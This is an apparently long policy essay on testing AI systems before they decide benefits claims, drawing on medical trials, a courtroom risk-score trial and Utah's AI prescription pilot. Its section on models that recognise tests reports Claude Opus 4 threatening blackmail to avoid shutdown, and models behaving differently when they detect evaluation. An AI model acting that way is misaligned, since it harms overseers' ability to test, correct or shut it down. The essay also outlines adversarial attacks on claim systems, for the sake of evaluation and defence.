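Some outcomes may change even when the claim does not, so testers need a control. Suppose they resubmit 1,000 claims unchanged and 38 outcomes change, then resubmit them with different names and 40 change. The totals are nearly the same, but if 32 of those 40 changes went against claimants with foreign-sounding names, the agency would have evidence of discrimination that the totals don't show.

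Testers should also try contradictory documents. If a payslip shows a monthly income of $1,400 and an employer's letter shows $1,100, the system should point out the conflict and ask the claimant or pass the file to an official, rather than silently choose one figure. Testers should include false statements too, because Matthew Dahl and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tended to accept false premises in legal questions. For example, if a claimant writes that another official has already accepted their diagnosis, the system should check this before relying on it.

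A one-sided legal argument can also mislead a model. In the car-accident case, one party cited a Hawaii judgment that resembled the case only superficially. GPT-4o mentioned the judgment in 6 of its 21 wrong decisions, while none of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned it. Forgery is harder to test for, because a consistent set of forged documents may look genuine to both software and officials. The agency would have to check such documents against tax or employment records.

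Claimants can exploit any remaining instability by applying repeatedly. If the system has a 5% chance of wrongly granting a particular claim each time, someone who submits it ten times has about a 40% chance of getting the money (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). The problem would remain even if the system always gave the same answer to the same file, because the claimant could alter the file slightly each time and learn which version succeeds. The successful wording might also work for everyone who copied it. Testers should submit series of related claims, and the agency should link each person's applications.

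### When testers find nothing

One successful attack proves that a system has a weakness. If testers find no weaknesses, the system may be robust, or they may not have looked hard enough. A good benchmark result doesn't show which is true. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, outside researchers manipulated the developer's chatbot even though the developer had reported high agreement with doctors.

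Random testing can't replace a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail. If the system decides 3,000 randomly chosen claims without an error, its error rate on ordinary claims is probably below about 0.1%. But an attacker could plant a passage in a claim that causes a wrong decision every time. That passage might not appear in any of the 3,000 test claims, and could appear in hundreds of claims once people heard about it.

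The test report should therefore state how many people searched for weaknesses, what skills they had, how long they spent and how many attempts they made. It should also state whether they could see the system's instructions and what they counted as a success. The agency can check the testers as it checks its officials, by planting known weaknesses in a test copy and counting how many the testers find.

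Two teams working independently can provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the weaknesses that the first team found, so its 15 may be about half of a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses, which is likely if they use similar methods.

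Testers should attack the system again after the supplier has fixed the weaknesses they found, because a fix might block the exact wording of an attack but not a slight variation.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on the AI system behaving the same way when the decisions are real, but models can often tell a test from real use. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, models estimated how likely each of 1,000 transcripts was to come from a test. Given a random test transcript and a random one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

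An AI model may behave very differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed its Claude Opus 4 model in an invented company, where the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic did not control whether the model treated the situation as real, so something else may explain part of the gap. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, later altered models' written reasoning and found that awareness of a test itself reduced covert misbehaviour.

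In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts contributed to, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had not formally assessed Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's output referred to being tested so often that Apollo did not think the test results would reveal much without substantial further experiments.

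None of these experiments involved benefits claims, and there is no obvious reason why a model would calculate someone's income differently in a test. It might still check a file more carefully if there are signs that the answer will be marked. In one set of runs, Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment, and its decisions did not change. This is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-5 may have recognised the invented case as a test in the other runs too.

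The agency can make a test harder for the system to recognise by using real files and the same instructions, format and software as in live work. It can also search the system's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although the system may recognise a test without mentioning it. If the system has a lower error rate on the test files than on similar claims from daily work, the agency should rely on the error rate from daily work.

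## Running a trial before the decisions bind

Benchmarks and adversarial tests can't fully show how often an AI system would be wrong about the claims that arrive each day. The benefits agency could find out by letting the system decide those claims, but claimants would then suffer from its mistakes. Medicine has dealt with this problem for much longer, because a drug that looks promising in a laboratory may still harm the people who take it.

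### How medicine tests a new drug

A new drug normally goes through several phases of testing, in an order that limits the damage a bad drug can do. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. Phase 4 comes after approval, when researchers watch for harms too rare to have appeared earlier.

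American law came to require such evidence after two disasters. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress made manufacturers show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were safe. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by also requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked.

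The statute calls this proof "substantial evidence". According to the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), it must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Administrative lawyers use the same phrase for a much weaker standard. When a court reviews a refusal of disability benefits, substantial evidence means only evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. An agency that promises "substantial evidence" for its AI system should specify which standard it means.

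Each feature of a well-controlled trial prevents a particular mistake:

- **A control group.** Many patients recover without treatment, and an agency's error rate might fall because this year's claims are simpler. Comparing two groups over the same period avoids crediting the drug or the AI system with such changes.
- **Random allocation.** Doctors might give a new drug to their healthier patients, and managers might give an AI system the easy claims. A British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, used random numbers to prevent this.
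- **Blinding.** People who know which patients received the drug may see improvements that aren't there.
- **Outcomes fixed in advance.** Researchers who measure 20 things can otherwise report only the one that went well.

The trial also has to measure an outcome that matters. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they expected the drugs to prevent deaths. A trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

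Drug trials commonly use a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, which means that a drug with no effect would succeed by chance in at most 1 trial in 40. The chance that a successful drug works can be higher or lower than 97.5%, because it also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. If 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, about 90 of the working drugs will succeed. About 23 of the other 900 will also succeed, so a fifth of the successes will be false. If 500 of the drugs work, only about 3% of the successes will be false. An agency whose AI system did badly in earlier tests should therefore be less convinced by a successful trial.

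For decades the FDA usually expected two successful trials. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for new drugs, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* reports. Congress had allowed this since 1997. In its draft guidance, the FDA still expects the single trial to be highly persuasive unless it has strong supporting evidence, such as trials of closely related drugs.

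In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed extending prior approval to software. A new federal agency would classify algorithms by the harm they could do, keep certain kinds off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, and restrict how people used them afterwards. Tutt argued that lawsuits and criminal penalties would not be enough to control such complex products. But an approval rule for products for sale could miss a system that a benefits agency built for itself. A central regulator would also struggle to approve one system for every agency, because agencies apply different rules to different kinds of files.

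### The first diagnostic AI to work without a clinician

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic damage that can lead to blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision.

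Ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinal damage. Existing staff, who had never photographed an eye, took the pictures after four hours of training. The test was realistic because the same sort of people would use the system outside the trial.

For the reference standard, specialist photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retinas. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the AI system's results. The system therefore had to match experts who had better images. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept IDx from accessing the system or the results until the data were final.

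The researchers set separate targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detected) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the system cleared).

| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

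Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its targets, and both estimates were above them. But the interval for sensitivity starts below 85%, so the trial gives strong evidence that the true figure is above 75% and weaker evidence that it is above 85%. An agency that publishes a target should state whether the estimate or the whole interval has to exceed it.

The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants. The system missed 25 of the 198 with more than mild disease, though it detected all 16 with the most advanced form. It wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 others. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading, so the researchers repeated the analysis, assuming the system had been wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still high enough to rule out 75%. The benefits agency could treat claims with missing results in the same way.

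An almost identical system had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the practices. The choice of reference standard can matter even more. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Dutch study in which a version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% when specialists graded the images by one set of criteria and 68% when they used another.

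The authorisation covered only adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no diagnosis of retinal damage. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* explains that, for usable images, the system could either refer the patient to an eye specialist or recommend another screening in 12 months. A specialist would examine everyone the system flagged, so a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary appointment. Nobody would routinely check the people it cleared until their next screening. In the benefits agency, the closest arrangement would be a system that grants some claims and passes every doubtful one to an official.

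The trial had no comparison group examined by doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale, but those specialists saw different patients. The trial also measured diagnoses, not how many people kept their sight. The FDA accepted a fixed performance standard, but an agency that claims its system is better than its officials has to test both the system and the officials.

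### What later medical trials add

A system can help people just by being available. In the ACCESS trial, researchers randomly offered some young people with diabetes an autonomous AI eye examination during a clinic visit and referred the others to a specialist. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the AI system raised the share who completed the screening to 100%. A benefits system that answers immediately might also help people who would otherwise abandon their claims. A comparison of error rates would not show this effect.

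Much of the best recent evidence concerns AI that works with doctors. In a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, AI sent about 90% of examinations to one radiologist instead of the usual two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening with AI detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual arrangement, with the same rate of false alarms. But radiologists still read the images, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published up to 2025, found no adequate evidence for replacing them. It also found that AI accuracy varied so much between studies that each screening programme should test a system locally.

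In *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, Sullivan (2026) argues that trials should assess the whole course of care, including follow-up, system failures and changes to the model. For the benefits agency, this would mean counting the claims the system can't process and measuring how long claimants wait while someone else handles them.

### A risk score in the courtroom

Courts can run randomised trials too. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a score called the Public Safety Assessment at defendants' first hearings. The score uses age, criminal history and current charges to estimate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns it into a recommendation. The commissioner in charge of the hearing then releases the defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or requires cash bail. The commissioner and the lawyers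 received the score in a randomly chosen half of the hearings.

The score changed some decisions. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the score and 58% when the commissioner didn't. But the share of cases with a new crime was 28% with the score and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score also had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

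Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons: the score was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and bail may have deterred very few of them. They estimate that the type of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If the second explanation is right, even a perfect score would have achieved little. A trial that measured only whether commissioners followed the recommendations would have looked like a success. The same concern applies in medicine, where *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* concludes that the evidence that AI changes what doctors do is stronger than the evidence that it helps their patients.

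*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone, using 1,891 early cases from the trial, about 40% of the total. The paper's "judges" are the commissioners. It counts two kinds of decision as errors: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have offended on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then offended. Judges made about as many errors with the score as without it.

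The score never decided cases alone, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have performed. In the 943 hearings without the score, its recommendation would have differed from the judge's decision in 284. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond where the score would have recommended cash bail, so the researchers could see whether the person offended. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail where the score would have recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results for the score that were consistent with the data from both halves of the trial.

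The score would have required cash bail in 36% of the 943 hearings, compared with 25% for the judges, and much of the additional cash bail was unnecessary. Overall, the judges were clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. At lower weights the data were inconclusive, but they did not favour the score at any weight the researchers tried. For new violent crimes, the threshold was only 0.35 in a longer 2024 version of the paper.

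Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide the cases from the information used to calculate the score. It too required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. This is weak evidence about the models available in December 2026, especially since Llama 3 was given only a dozen facts about each person rather than the full file. The method is more useful than the result, because a court could apply it to a new model without giving that model any authority.

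Newer tools may help people more than the Dane County score did. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked requests for judgment against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. On requirements that involved searching many documents, AI assistance reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The study was a simulation, but it suggests that officials with good AI advice may be much harder to outperform than officials alone.

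### Designing the agency's trial

The benefits agency could run its trial in two stages. The first is shadow testing, in which officials decide every claim as usual and the AI system decides the same claims, but no one acts on its outputs. The officials must not see those outputs, or the trial would measure how officials decide with AI advice.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a recent British study, shows why live cases are useful even after extensive testing. The researchers first tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms, where it found 54.1% of cancers and the first radiologist found 43.7%. They then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to adjust its threshold for flagging a case. The agency should make such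 adjustments before it starts counting errors in the trial. It should then lock the system and keep the supplier away from the results, as the IDx-DR researchers did.

A panel of experts then decides the claims without seeing either decision. If the agency also wants the panel to grade the written reasons, staff should put them all into the same format, because experts may recognise a model's style. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a comparable review in which ten clinicians each checked suggestions for 80 patient visits without knowing whether a model or the treating clinicians had made them.

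Shadow testing can't show how claimants would respond to the system, for example whether they would understand its letters, send a missing document or give up. In the second stage, the agency would therefore randomly divide new claims among officials alone, officials with AI advice and the AI system. The system would correspond with the claimants in its group and propose each decision, but an official would have to adopt the decision before it took legal effect. The agency would score each proposal before the official changed it. It would also record how long people waited, how many abandoned their claims and how many eligible claimants were paid.

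Officials should stay in one group instead of switching between claims with and without AI advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that as people get used to an algorithm, they may trust it too much, start ignoring its warnings or learn when it is reliable, which can affect their decisions on cases without it. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with this problem. They suggest giving some decision-makers the algorithm throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop using it at randomly chosen times. Results from those who stop would show whether officials had lost skills by relying on the advice.

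### How many claims the trial needs

To show that its AI system is about as accurate as its officials, the agency first chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall it would accept. It can then estimate the number of claims it needs in each group:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

Here p is the true error rate, which the formula assumes is the same for the system and the officials, and d is the margin. The term p(1 − p) reflects how much results vary by chance, and the factor of 2 accounts for this variation in both groups. The number 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, and 1.28 corresponds to 90% power, meaning a 90% chance that the trial succeeds if the system and the officials are equally accurate.

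With a total error rate of 14% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the trial needs about 2,800 claims per group (2 × 0.14 × 0.86 × 10.5 / 0.03²). Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

| What the trial should show | Assumed error rates | Claims per group |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors less than 3 points worse | 14% for both | 2,800 |
| Total errors less than 2 points worse | 14% for both | 6,300 |
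| Wrongful denials less than 1 point worse | 8% for both | 15,500 |
| Fewer wrongful denials than officials | 5% for the AI system, 8% for officials | 1,400 |

The last row uses the same method, but adds the two separate values of p(1 − p) and replaces the margin with the expected 3-point improvement. An agency that expects its system to be clearly better can show this with far fewer claims than it would need to show that the system is almost as good.

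A wider margin makes the trial cheaper but allows more errors. With 100,000 claims a year, an agency that chooses a 3-point margin accepts the risk of up to 3,000 extra errors a year, and a 1-point margin on wrongful denials means accepting the risk that up to 1,000 more people are wrongly refused. The agency should decide how many extra errors it could justify to the public, then pay for a trial large enough to rule out more than that.

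Showing that a system is no worse than its comparator also has limited value if the comparator is poor. The FDA's draft guidance warns that two drugs can perform equally well in a trial because neither works. In a 2024 trial, an autonomous AI system classified bowel growths about as well as AI-assisted doctors, but *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* notes that overall accuracy was limited. If the agency's officials are badly overworked, matching their performance is weak evidence that the system decides well.

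### Deciding the same claims twice

In the shadow-testing stage, the officials and the AI system decide the same claims, so neither can look better just because it got easier ones. Medical researchers use this approach when they can. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), for example, actors presented the same invented illnesses to three AI systems and to human doctors.

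If each claim can only be granted or refused, and there is one correct answer, the officials and the system are both right or both wrong whenever they agree. Only the claims on which they disagree affect the difference between their error rates. The number of claims needed is then:

n = q × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

where q is the share of claims on which they disagree. Suppose both are wrong on 14% of claims and they disagree on 10%. With a 3-point margin, the agency needs about 1,200 claims, each decided twice, instead of 2,800 in each of two groups. If their mistakes were completely unrelated, they would disagree on about 24% of claims and the agency would need 2,800 claims in total, which is still half as many.

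The panel's work shrinks even more because the experts need to decide only the 120 or so disputed claims to estimate the difference in error rates. They should also decide a random sample of the other claims, so that the agency can discover mistakes its officials and the AI system share. The agency should mix the two groups so that the experts can't tell which claims are disputed.

The trial may still be too small to measure error rates precisely for particular groups. If 5% of claimants have a certain disability, a sample of 2,800 claims will include about 140 of theirs, and an observed error rate of 14% would have a confidence interval from roughly 8% to 20%. The agency could deliberately include more of these claimants and adjust the overall result to account for this, as the IDx-DR researchers did when they recruited extra people at high risk of the disease.

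The agency should also name the groups it will compare before the trial starts. In a 1988 trial, aspirin clearly reduced deaths after heart attacks, yet it seemed slightly harmful to patients born under Gemini or Libra. The researchers reported this to show how misleading comparisons between subgroups can be. If officials make 100 severe errors a year, a sample of 2,800 claims would contain only about three, so the agency would still need its separate test set for those errors.

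### Objections to randomising legal decisions

Many people would object to a lottery deciding whether a person or an AI system handles their case. The law is supposed to treat similar people alike, but two claimants with the same illness might get different decisions because of the lottery.

Many courts already assign cases to judges more or less at random, and the results can differ enormously from judge to judge, as they did for the Colombian asylum seekers in Miami. A trial would use similar randomness to learn which process makes fewer mistakes. American courts have also tolerated experiments with benefits. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court let New York test work requirements for welfare recipients in only some districts.

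This reply is only partly convincing. When courts assign cases by lottery, every judge in the pool has legal authority to decide them, but the AI system has none. So either an official has to adopt each of the system's decisions during the trial, or the law has to permit the transfer of authority first. The agency also needs to be unsure which process is better. If shadow testing has already shown that the system wrongly refuses many more people, randomly assigning claimants to it would be indefensible.

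Consent is harder to obtain for these trials than for medical ones. Everyone in the IDx-DR trial gave written consent. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis depended on defendants not knowing whether the judge had seen the score, because knowing might have changed their behaviour. Someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent may not feel free to refuse, and if only confident claimants volunteered, the results might not apply to the rest. A study can be unfair even if it is exempt from the usual consent requirements of American research rules, as many federally supported studies of public benefit programmes are.

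Shadow testing avoids most of this difficulty because it changes nobody's decision, though the agency still has to protect claimants' data. In the second stage, the agency should tell everyone about the trial and let them choose to have an official decide their claim instead, without delaying it. It should also report how many do so and how they differ from those who don't.

Another objection is that a trial could be out of date before it ends. Griffin and colleagues published their summary in January 2024, more than six years after the Dane County trial began, and developers now replace models within months. The county didn't wait for that summary, and Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that it would supply the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

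Dane County's researchers had to wait two years to see how defendants behaved. A benefits agency with 100,000 claims a year needs only about three weeks to receive 5,600, enough for two groups of 2,800, and a panel of experts can start deciding them immediately. Once the panel has finished, the agency can run a new model on the same files in a day or so, adding fresh claims in case the supplier has adjusted the model to the old ones. Its findings on letters, waiting times and appeals may also remain useful after the model changes. But the agency can't assume that a newer model is at least as accurate, and should keep using the version it tested until the new one has passed. It could agree in advance which small changes don't need another full trial.

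The hardest objection to answer is that AI could damage the legal system in ways that no individual case would show. Officials might lose the ability to decide difficult claims, appeals might overwhelm a tribunal, or legislators might gradually rewrite the law to suit the software. A trial can measure some of this. Wang and Baiocchi's design tests for lost skills, and an agency could assign whole offices to the AI system to see how nearby tribunals cope, although it would need many offices for a precise answer. Changes in the law could take decades and would affect claimants in both groups in the trial, so comparing the groups would not reveal them. A legislature that fears such changes must decide whether to accept that risk without waiting for trial results.

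## Handing over authority in stages

A trial of a few thousand claims can measure ordinary mistakes, but it will contain very few severe ones. An agency can gather more evidence by transferring authority gradually and checking the results at each step. Utah adopted such a plan for its prescription-renewal pilot, which began in January 2026.

### How the Utah pilot works

A prescription gives a pharmacist legal permission to supply a drug. State and federal laws allow only licensed medical professionals to write one, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports. Software has no licence, so Utah had to suspend some of its own rules before software could prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend rules for one company at a time, for a limited period, if the relevant regulator agrees.

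The company is Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 even though the title calls it a draft. The state's licensing division agreed not to treat the system's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal. Patients kept their right to sue.

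A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the latest prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It sends the prescription to a pharmacy if a renewal seems appropriate, and otherwise passes the patient to a physician. It may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

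### Three phases and no pass mark

The agreement divides the transfer into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians do | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | Advisory |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Review every renewal afterwards | Binding |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Review 5–10% of renewals each month | Binding |

Legal power moves to the system between phases 1 and 2. From then on, a patient may take the pills before a physician reviews the case, although the pharmacist can still refer a doubtful renewal to a physician. Every prescription still carries a physician's name, but in phase 3 the named physician never sees most of them.

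Press accounts have described a lighter check than the signed agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the company as sampling 10% of cases in phase 2, but the agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000 cases.

In phase 1, the agreement requires Doctronic to measure the share of requests the system approves, how often physicians agree with the system, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase 2 adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase 3 adds speed and customer satisfaction. The parties called these measures "benchmarks" but set no target for any of them. If physicians agreed with the system 91% of the time, nobody could tell from the agreement whether the system had passed. The approval rate is a particularly poor measure without a target, because a company can raise it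 by approving doubtful requests.

Utah has since set agreement thresholds for other companies. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Under the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots in which the AI system starts a treatment need at least 95%, and the system must never miss a "hard stop", a condition that requires it to hand the patient to a person. Two independent physicians must approve each of those prescriptions at first, which is harder to achieve than one physician's approval, so the 95% threshold is stricter than it looks for a riskier task.

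A pass mark on a small sample is still a weak test. With 250 requests, "more than 98%" agreement allows up to four disagreements, and a system with four could have a true disagreement rate from about 0.4% to 4%.

The state also changed how the 250 cases are counted. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, but the signed agreement required only 250 patients in total, little more than one per drug. The amended terms require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance, and the state must approve the move. This correction was important because 250 safe renewals of allergy tablets would be no evidence about the safety of renewing blood thinners.

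### A benchmark, an attack and five months of use

The Utah pilot has produced evidence of all three main kinds.

| Evidence | What it tested | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 500 urgent-care consultations | Same treatment plan as the clinician in 99.2%, same main diagnosis in 81% | Doctronic's scientists |
| Adversarial testing | The system under deliberate misuse | "Potential vulnerabilities" | An outside team |
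| Track record | Renewal requests in the first five months | Renewal recommended in 72%; physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations | Doctronic's physicians |

The 99.2% comes from urgent care, where a clinician diagnoses someone who has just become ill. Renewing a prescription is a different task, because the clinician has to notice when a drug that suited the patient last year no longer does. The gap between 81% and 99.2% also suggests that the test was easy to pass, presumably because many minor illnesses call for the same treatment. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

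The state has disclosed little about the adversarial tests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave the finding one sentence in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot. It then said that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops are a good safeguard against people seeking opioids, but the assurance about typical users does not answer the testers, who were investigating what atypical users could do.

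The five-month results are the only evidence about the right task. For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended about 720 renewals, and the reviewing physician accepted about 655 of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 65 or so. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually agreed with the system's recommendation. Doctronic could therefore report that at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

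That second review could only raise the score. Nobody reported sending the 655 accepted renewals to a second physician, who might have objected to some of them. Whether the system would pass elsewhere in Utah's programme also depends on which figure is used. A score of 97% would meet the 95% threshold but not the 98% one, and 91% would meet neither.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, saw the system's recommendation and relied on the information it had gathered. They could notice a bad inference from a patient's answers, but would have had difficulty noticing a question the system should have asked but didn't. Their agreement is evidence of how physicians decide when they have AI advice, so it doesn't independently confirm the system's decisions.

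The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with one another. This is encouraging for ordinary judgment calls, but if competent physicians differ on roughly one renewal in ten, their rate of agreement can't reveal a dangerous error that happens once in a thousand renewals.

The system passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. Reviewers thought 69% of the clinical referrals were right and 31% were overly cautious. An unnecessary referral takes some of a patient's time, but a wrong renewal can injure them, so wrongly refusing a renewal is the safer mistake here. At the benefits agency, wrongly granting a benefit is usually safer than wrongly denying one.

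### The medical board's demand to stop

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on physicians' licences, learned of the pilot only after it launched. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter on 20 April 2026 that called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

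The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to examine the data and help assess later proposals. The physicians' approval of every renewal was a good reason to let phase 1 continue, but it did not support starting phase 2.

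In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed the board's concern about missing information. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their kidney function, blood pressure or recent diagnoses. Officials conceded that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or speak to a physician. They argued that requiring this would hold the system to a higher standard than ordinary practice, in which busy clinicians approve renewals in batches and pharmacists may issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

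The office was right to ask what the system would replace, but it had no error rate for ordinary renewals and acknowledged that national data on how closely clinicians check them are limited. Without that error rate, neither the board nor the state can show whether patients are safer with the system. The benefits are also unmeasured. Officials cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed, but the pilot has not yet shown that easier renewals prevent any of those deaths.

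The American College of Physicians (2026) joined the criticism in June, opposing autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence supports them. The state has since begun an outside evaluation, formed a working group with the board, and removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

About seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the office said that any extension would need a new decision. That month Utah added three pilots, including one for first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). According to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026), all three could eventually operate without human review. The state was thus expanding the programme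 before publishing any results from a phase in which the AI system decided alone.

### The rule of three

Suppose Doctronic's system completes phase 1 without a single severe error. How large could its true rate of severe errors still be?

If the rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. At a rate of 1.2%, the chance of seeing none in 250 cases is about 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. After 250 cases without a severe error, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1.2%.

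Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 gives a general formula. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small rates the upper limit is

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised it among doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The table applies the rule to the benefits agency, at an assumed 100,000 claims a year.

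| Cases without a severe error | Highest rate still plausible | Severe errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (Utah's phase 1) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
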